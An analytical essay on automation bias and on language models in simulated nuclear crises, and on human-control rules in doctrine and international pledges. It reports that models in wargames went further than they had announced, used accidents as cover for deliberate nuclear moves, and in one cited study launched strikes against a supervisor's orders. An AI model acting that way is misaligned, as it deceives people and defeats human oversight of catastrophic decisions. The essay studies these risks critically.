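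On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Scharre's *Army of None* differs from *A Stable Nuclear Future?* on human control in this case. Scharre writes that the computer had tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to get ready but did not order them to fire, and the system fired by itself because it was in automatic mode. If Scharre is right, the crew never had a chance to reject the error, because they didn't realise that getting the launchers ready would make them fire.

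An Army briefing later recommended that crews operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. But Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, and a crew slowed by manual control might have missed some of them.

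The authorities were lenient after both the Vincennes and the Tornado shootdowns. Crist issued a letter of censure to the Vincennes officer who had not checked the altitude, but the defence secretary ordered it withdrawn after Crowe objected. US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Petrov, by contrast, was reprimanded for not following protocol, according to Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Three cases cannot establish a rule, but an officer who knew of them might conclude that accepting an alarm is safer for a career than rejecting one.

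### Whether training and displays can help

The best reply to these cases is that people can learn to catch machine errors and make plenty of errors without machines. Horowitz expects experience to help, but experience with a machine that is nearly always right could make people worse at catching its errors. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

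If software makes one mistake in every 1,000 assessments and an officer sees 20 a day, she will see a mistake about once every 50 working days. Adding deliberate mistakes to her training could give her more practice at catching them. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. A nuclear warning system would have to keep such tests in a separate simulator to avoid another false alarm like the one in November 1979.

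In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense if omissions come from not looking at the right instrument, since knowing about the bias does not give an officer more time to look.

Better displays can shorten the search. The Vincennes inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The inquiry also asked the Navy to find a way for the code reader to follow the selected aircraft. Later Navy-funded research on tactical decisions under stress produced a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against each explanation of an aircraft's behaviour. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend a similar mix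 of training, design and better procedures.

Even a biased person may make fewer mistakes with AI than without it. Suppose an unaided officer is wrong 15 per cent of the time and an AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and that the officer catches 40 per cent of the AI's errors but rejects 2 per cent of its right answers. Together they are wrong about 5 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02). For most military tasks that would be a large improvement. In nuclear warning, however, the average error rate matters less than the chance of acting on a false alarm, and an AI could lower the average while raising that chance.

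### From operators to presidents

The pilots and students could catch an error by looking at an instrument in front of them, but a president can't check the data this way because officers have already interpreted it before the call begins. The captain of the Vincennes was in a similar position. He relied on a trusted adviser, who relied on what a more junior operator had said. A four-star general could likewise pass an AI's error on to a president as the general's own considered view.

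Advisers might catch what a leader misses, but only if they have different information. *Automation Bias and Errors* found that pairs of students made as many errors as people working alone. If four advisers check separately and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. If all four depend on the same software-generated summary, that chance could be little better than 30 per cent. A short deadline makes separate checks less likely, since there may be time for only one briefing.

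Leaders also have some advantages over operators and survey volunteers. No superior will punish a president for rejecting an alarm, and the stakes may make a president more careful than a volunteer. Stress and inexperience could outweigh these advantages, and nobody has tested heads of state. A president whose submarines would survive an attack can also wait to see whether anything lands, which the Patriot crew thought they could not do. Waiting would expose a false alarm even if every adviser had believed it.

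## What language models do in simulated crises

A president who waits to see whether an alarm is real also has to guess what the opponent will do next. The opponent's next move may depend partly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, if its officials use them to draft options. Researchers have tested these models by having them play leaders in invented crises or by asking them what a government should do. The results give some idea of the advice an opponent might receive, but much less of how quickly it would act.

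### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only one of the five that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer.

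Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis game to experts and models that same year. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. But in the National Security Institute's Taiwan game, the AI was the more defensive side, so even the early results were mixed.

### Kenneth Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much more detailed game, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

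On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne rated by how escalatory they were. Returning all forces to their starting positions was rated 0, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward 175, a limited nuclear strike 450, threatening to destroy cities 850, and full nuclear war 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the ratings. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

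Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
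| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed far more under a deadline than the other models did. Its win rate rose from 0 to 75 per cent, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900, a level between threatening cities and issuing a final warning. Claude behaved much the same with or without a deadline. It won less often under a deadline mainly because it lost all three of those games to GPT-5.2, which it had beaten in all three of their games without a deadline.

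GPT-5.2's rivals did not predict the change because they based their forecasts on its earlier restraint. Near the end of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would mobilise its conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes.

In 21 games, no model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which were the actions below 0 and ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was the return to starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models less likely to concede, or that their reasoning treats any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may explain much of this pattern, because a side that conceded could lose territory and gained no credit for the lives it saved.

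#### Accidents and the 95 per cent figure

The game also included accidents. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the affected side knew the change was accidental. Models sometimes exploited the confusion instead of clearing it up. Claude, for example, reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

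Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from this rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the rule changed both into attacks on cities. It apparently won both games, so two of its six wins under a deadline may have resulted from accidents. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of full nuclear war.

The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only escalate a simulated crisis, and that Payne's charts count the results of the 46 accidents as the models' own behaviour.

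Payne's most widely reported finding is that 95 per cent of games included tactical nuclear use, but he seems to count every action at 450 or above, which includes threats against cities as well as actual strikes. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose such actions at most 11 per cent of the time. Still, the models used nuclear weapons fairly readily. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that they were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

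#### How far to trust the deadline result

GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models, winning six of the eight with a deadline and none of the four without one. If deadlines made no difference and the six wins fell at random among the 12 games, the chance that none would fall among the four without a deadline is about 3 per cent. But the result may partly reflect the choice of opponents, because GPT-5.2 faced Claude, the strongest player in games without a deadline, in three of the four games without a deadline and only three of the eight with one.

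A bigger problem is that the scenarios in which Payne set deadlines also contained other reasons to escalate. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they read that with the regime's survival at stake, "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those words as much as to the deadline. One of its two accidental nuclear wars came on turn 5 of a scenario with a 15-turn limit, well before the deadline.

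Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when nobody enforced the deadline. That would be a fairer comparison, but he gives no figures for it. No human played in the tournament, and newer models have since replaced the three that did.

### A last turn is different from a short clock

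Payne's deadlines limited how many moves a model could make, not how long it could think about each one. The models went through the same steps every turn with or without a deadline, and each side wrote an average of about 1,200 words a turn over the whole tournament. D in the earlier formula stayed the same. A president with six minutes, by contrast, may have no time to consult anyone.

A player can have good reason to take more risks near the end even with unlimited time to think. Suppose the losing side has a 5 per cent chance each turn of recovering by ordinary means. Its chance of recovering with T turns left is 1 − 0.95ᵀ, which is 87 per cent with 40 turns left, 46 per cent with 12 and 5 per cent with one. If a nuclear strike offers a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the player ignores the harm it does, striking looks better than waiting once 13 or fewer turns remain. A losing ice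 hockey team makes a similar calculation when it swaps its goalkeeper for an extra attacker in the final minutes.

GPT-5.2's explanation fits this. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and chose a limited nuclear strike. Being on the last turn may not be enough to make it strike, since on turn 40 of another game that it was also losing, it still gave avoiding nuclear use as one of its aims. In the minerals game, it had been told that the side with more territory at the deadline would take everything, so the threat of total loss probably mattered too.

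A better test of time pressure on a model would limit how much it can reason before each move without changing the number of moves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models, in which models with stronger reasoning still made catastrophic choices and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. That suggests extra reasoning does not reliably make a model safer. The study does not show whether extra minutes would help a president, who could use them to find new information or hear an objection.

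Payne's result is more useful as a warning about ultimatums. Suppose a government gives an AI-advised opponent 48 hours to withdraw its troops. The opponent's software has recommended restraint for weeks, and the government has learned to expect it. As the deadline approaches, the software might treat the next move as the last chance to avoid defeat and recommend something much more drastic. The government would then have to revise its view of the opponent when it had the least time to do so. This is speculative, since officials on the other side could reject the advice.

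Leaders might also trust an opponent too much because it had been honest earlier. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when it chose actions low on the ladder, but when it chose actions between 200 and 500, mostly nuclear threats and demonstrations, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Leaders facing such an opponent would need longer to work out what its statements meant.

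### Making models less escalatory

Elbaum and Panter found that simple changes to how people use a model can make it escalate less. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, and ran each version ten times. Some versions lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and others added fewer than 50 words to its instructions. Action scores ranged from −2 for peace moves to 60 for a nuclear attack.

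| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to weigh its aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks; the ten unmodified runs had included about six in total. Tension still rose over the 14 days, but the final day's score was about 40 per cent lower than without the instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for limits on such models in national security.

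The experiment tested one small model and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so it supports a narrower conclusion. The ease of the fix is also concerning. If a few dozen words can make a model more cautious, a few dozen others could probably make it more aggressive, and a rival government could not see which words an opponent's staff had used.

### The same model, different answers

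Benchmarks test models on many separate questions instead of having them play through a crisis. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country was deciding and how the question was worded, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Threats to use them were much more common. Together, threats and use made up between 8 and 23 per cent of each model's answers, with the lowest share from ERNIE and the highest from GLM, both Chinese models.

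The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. An official who already wanted to make the threat could keep asking until the model recommended it. Consistency does not make a model safe, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

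The country a model advised affected its choices more than the wording did. Models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But in an earlier foreign-policy benchmark described by Elbaum and Panter, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two benchmarks used different questions and models, so neither reliably predicts how software would advise a particular country.

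Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear options by 4.2 percentage points, far less than the change Payne saw. So a threat to survival may not by itself explain Payne's result, although a single question cannot reproduce a long game that the model is losing.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest against a rival that could not retaliate. Their instructions were to win and did not mention civilians. When its side was far ahead and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it did so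 in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was losing badly, the language made little difference.

The language the model reasoned in seems to have mattered most. Telling Claude to reason in English raised its launch rate in the winning position from 40 to 93 per cent, although the question was already in English. When told to reason in Japanese about the same English question, it launched 37 per cent of the time. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Switching languages would still be a poor safeguard. Five of the nine models showed no Japanese effect, and although Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese than in English, it launched every time in French and Portuguese.

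GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long contest between two nuclear powers | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 games, counting both sides of its game against itself |
| Payne, with a deadline | Similar contest with 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or above in all 8 games |
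| Touchent | Last round against a rival that cannot retaliate | Launched in all 90 runs in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | Separate multiple-choice questions | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers on escalation |

Someone who saw only one row could conclude that GPT-5.2 was very cautious or very dangerous, depending on the row. In both of the situations where it escalated most, it was told that time to win was running out, which is at least consistent with Payne's finding.

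Newer models have had less testing. In an informal experiment from November 2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5, another Claude model, and did not appear in Opus 5.5. Despite the title, this dilemma did not involve nuclear weapons. The results suggest that a newer model's restraint can still depend on whom it would be attacking.

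### Prompts, training text and real opponents

Critics argue that the results of these games reflect the researchers' setup or the models' training text more than how any government would behave. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that models escalate because of the objectives they are given. In their game, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, even after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The states used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version of the game only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves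 instead of choosing from a list, and they say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

Other simulations have ended less violently than Payne's. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes runs in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemates were more common than victories. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, but his rules ended a game as soon as one side got far enough ahead.

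War on the Rocks also published the more basic objection that researchers run wargames to study human judgement, which is shaped by the players' careers, institutions and fears. A model has none of these, so replacing the players with models removes what the game was meant to study. This objection seems right if the aim is to predict how a president would behave, but it has less force if the aim is to learn what advice a model would give.

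Payne answers the charge that his prompts determined the results by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently with the same prompts. But the prompts could still have pushed all three towards escalation. The critics' two explanations can both be true. Touchent's language effect suggests that training text matters, and League and Dawson's result suggests that objectives do too.

Which explanation is right may not matter much to someone facing an AI-advised opponent, because the opponent's software will also have training text and instructions. But nobody outside the opponent's government knows what those instructions are. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare models they tested.

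AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will not give nuclear decisions to models, partly because an enemy could manipulate the data the models rely on. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this. He is more concerned about models that help select targets or assess how an opponent will respond. But in his game the models acted as the leaders, so it provides little evidence of how much of a model's advice a human leader would accept.

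Matlin (2026), in *Position*, proposes that such games be used only as stress tests of the models, and that no government base plans or crisis decisions on a game without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Matlin warns of "decision laundering", which presumably means using a simulation to make a choice already made look objective. Matlin also warns that a model can escalate the crisis through its account of events if it also decides what happens after each move. Rivera and colleagues used a model in this way, whereas Payne used fixed rules.

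### Models that advise people

In all these experiments, models played or answered without a person deciding whether to take their advice. A person might reject a reckless recommendation, or might accept it because of automation bias. The student experiment on North Korea came closer to testing this, but the researcher wrote the advice attributed to the AI. Jensen and colleagues list how people and models work together as a subject for future research. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) had already called for experimental wargames on how AI decision support might change a nuclear crisis.

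Payne's deadline finding suggests one such experiment. Human teams would get advice from a real model while facing an ultimatum, and the organisers would separately vary how long each team had to think and how many moves remained. If teams followed the model's most aggressive advice mainly when they had little time to think, time pressure would be weakening the human check on the model. If they followed it mainly on the last move, regardless of thinking time, the ultimatum would be the more likely cause.

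## What doctrine and international commitments say about human control

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon has rules meant to preserve human judgment over autonomous weapons. Very few of these promises and rules mention time, so a government could keep almost all of them while giving that person ten seconds to decide.

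### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and it does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out.

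Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying this phrase over from the 2012 version without clarifying it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The time available to engage the target is one factor. So the rule may require less judgment from a crew that has less time, and it doesn't oblige their superiors to give them more time.

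This flexibility is useful because some attacks leave very little time to respond. A missile that skims the sea might come over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away and, at 300 metres a second, hit the ship 83 seconds later. A rule that gave the crew five minutes to think would prevent them from defending themselves. But the same wording applies to a planned strike on a fixed building, where a commander could easily allow an hour.

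The directive mentions time in two places, and neither gives a person longer to decide. The first limits how long a weapon can act alone. It must complete its attack within a period and an area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The second exempts some weapons from the review by three senior officials that most autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", although ordinary testing rules still apply. Patriot batteries would probably be exempt. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide.

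A person's judgment can also go out of date before the weapon arrives. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, or whether someone has to decide again. Even a commander who thought carefully about the first target might not have considered what the drones actually hit.

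The directive's biggest gap is its scope. It excludes cyber weapons, although physical limits would constrain a "flash war" least in cyberspace. It also excludes systems that are not weapons. The Maven software that recommended targets in Iran probably falls outside it, because Maven analyses and recommends but does not fire. Staff who use Maven are still subject to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, but these require only "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is just as vague.

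In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which concerns who gives orders rather than how long they have to decide. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a human on the loop would be enough. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax the requirement for human judgment in some lower-risk weapons. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

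Congress may also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the military keep records of how it selected targets. If those records included the time of each approval, they could show how long people spent on the check. The full Senate had apparently not passed the bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the committee's version with the one the House had passed.

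### Nuclear pledges and the word "informing"

The nuclear pledges differ mainly in how much of the process before a launch decision they cover.

| Text | What it promises | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if the action counts as critical |
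| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action | Yes, if the action counts as critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence law for fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decision | Hardly |
| Senate committee bill for fiscal 2027, not yet law | No AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | No |

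None of these passages mentions time. The word "informing" still matters because it extends the 2022 promises to the officers who interpret a warning and brief the leader. If a government fully automated its warning centre, so that software interpreted the sensor data and alerted the president directly, it would probably break the promise in the Nuclear Posture Review. It would not break the understanding between Biden and Xi, because the president would still make the decision.

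American law is closer to the Biden-Xi wording. The advocacy group Encode welcomed the fiscal 2025 law in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, describing it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final say over nuclear use. The Senate bill would also leave AI free to help choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning this, but the committee did not include the ban, according to the Arms Control Association.

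Even the broader promise does not guarantee anyone time to think, and keeping it could leave the leader with less time unless the state finds more minutes elsewhere. In the earlier illustration, a leader facing a submarine's missile had three minutes to decide. If the government kept its promise by adding a one-minute human check at three points in the warning process, the leader would have no time left. The checks might well be worth adding anyway, since they could stop a false alarm from reaching the leader.

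Horowitz writes that France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. The pledges themselves promise only human control over those decisions, so a state can honor its pledge and still have AI sort the evidence, draft the options and recommend one.

#### What has happened to the American pledges

The Biden administration turned its nuclear promise into an instruction to government agencies in October 2024. A framework accompanying its National Security Memorandum 25 banned agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Agencies could not get a waiver, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

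Trump's 2026 memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which very likely includes the framework and its nuclear ban. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC described the change as the removal of guardrails (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The public part of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but the President also ordered a classified annex that might.

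This does not mean that the United States has decided to let AI launch nuclear weapons, because the fiscal 2025 law is still in force and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal it. But that law says much less about warning and advice than the framework did, so the American commitment probably no longer covers the information a president receives.

The U.S. and Chinese governments each described the Biden-Xi understanding in their own summary of a meeting in Lima, two months before Biden left office, but never signed an agreement. Horowitz still cited it in spring 2026 as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war. That November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for agreements that would turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". Two years on, the understanding still seems to have no public definition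 of human control and no way to check it.

### Deciding faster than the enemy

The armed forces that promise human judgment also teach their officers to decide quickly. The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* (1997), which draws heavily on Boyd's ideas, calls decision-making a "time-competitive process" and describes deciding faster than the enemy as often a decisive advantage. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command and control calls for forces to "sense, make sense, and act" quickly enough to keep an information advantage. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy states that "speed wins".

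These documents refer to two kinds of speed. Hegseth was mostly writing about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI, while the Marine Corps manual is about how quickly a commander decides in battle. An armed force could buy software quickly without rushing the decisions it makes with it. But fast adoption leaves less time to test the software and train its users, and both affect how well people catch its errors.

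Suppose an enemy can act every 10 minutes and a commander's staff need 15 minutes to check a proposed strike. Doctrine that favors speed encourages the commander to decide in less than 10 minutes. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment, but if "appropriate" depends on the time available, the commander can decide after nine minutes and comply with both. In practice, speed then takes priority over the rule on human judgment, and no one has to acknowledge that the two conflict.

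Faster software could cut the 15-minute check to five, but nothing in Directive 3000.09 requires the commander to spend the minutes saved on judgment.

The Pentagon's recent priorities also suggest that speed is taking precedence. On 2 October 2026, a month after the deadline for updating the directive, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

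#### Chinese and Russian positions

Chinese military writers make some of the strongest claims about speed. China's 2019 defence white paper said war was moving towards "intelligentized" forms, meaning that AI is central to command as well as to weapons. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, describes officers and scholars who expect fighting to become too fast for human minds. One of them, Chen Hanghui, predicted that people would eventually have to hand most decisions to machines.

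This is a debate among military thinkers, not an order to Chinese forces. Other Chinese writers insist that commanders must keep the important decisions, and the ruling party has good reason to agree because it guards its control of the army. Still, an American planner who reads Chen may conclude that the United States must prepare to fight at machine speed, and a Chinese planner who reads Hegseth could conclude the same about China.

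China's diplomats support human control in general terms. In 2022 they proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined these so narrowly that the ban would affect very few systems. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started, and few commanders would want such a weapon.

Russia also accepts that people should control weapons, but says each state should choose its own methods. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, but does not cover how much time he has to decide or what information software may give him. Russia has not joined the 2022 statement by the three Western nuclear powers and is not on Horowitz's list of states that have made such commitments.

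American allies have their own wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. The British one calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. An Australian officer on a joint operation might work under several standards at once, and none of the phrases specifies how many minutes a check should take.

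### The United Nations and the Red Cross

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, mainly under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding agreement by 2026. According to Just Security, the talks had made only modest progress as of July 2026, partly because states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

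Drafts from these talks refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would limit how long a weapon may operate and over how large an area. Like the American directive, they limit the machine's operating time without guaranteeing a person time to decide. Because the talks are about weapons, even a successful treaty would probably leave out most decision-support software.

In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution, led by Mexico, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution called for human control and oversight of these systems and warned that AI could shorten the time available to act and respond. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions are not binding, and the states that would have to change their systems were the least willing to support this one. The United States and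 Russia both voted against it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has gone further than any government pledge described here. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), it suggested that decision-support systems may need to work at "human speed" rather than speed decisions up past the point where people can intervene. In 2021 it called for rules to ensure that people can supervise autonomous weapons and intervene in time.

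The "human speed" standard protects deliberation better than "in the loop" because it would clearly rule out approving a complicated target in 20 seconds. But it still needs a minimum review time, or at least a way to choose one, because an experienced officer might need two minutes to check a familiar kind of target and two hours to check an unfamiliar one. The Red Cross also cannot impose its standard, and its work mainly concerns protecting people in war, not how long a president has to answer a missile warning.

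Britain's latest proposal is broader and less specific. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction. The compact might help with crisis decisions if governments agreed to disclose military near misses, which they usually keep secret.

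### What a pledge can achieve

Horowitz defends modest agreements because even rivals want to avoid a war that neither chose. He thinks dialogue, shared norms and possibly agreements on human involvement in early warning could reduce that risk but not eliminate it. He worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, so his view deserves weight, but he is also partly defending his own work.

A pledge can have some effect inside a government even if other countries cannot verify it. An officer who objects to an automated warning system can point to the president's promise, and a legislator can ask whether a new programme is consistent with it. Breaking an explicit promise is also more embarrassing than changing an unannounced policy.

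Pledges can also reassure a rival, but only if some of the governments that would break one are unwilling to make it. In the earlier game, a government saw a 25 per cent chance that its opponent had removed its human pause, which was above the 20 per cent at which it would remove its own. Suppose that every state with a pause makes the pledge, and that a state without one makes it with probability c. After hearing the pledge, the government should put the chance that the pause is gone at:

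0.25c / (0.75 + 0.25c)

If every state without a pause is willing to lie, c is 1 and the chance is still 25 per cent, so the pledge achieves nothing. If half of these states refuse to lie, the chance falls to about 14 per cent and the government keeps its own pause. The break-even point is a c of 0.75, so in this invented example an unverifiable pledge is still useful if more than a quarter of these states would refuse to make it.

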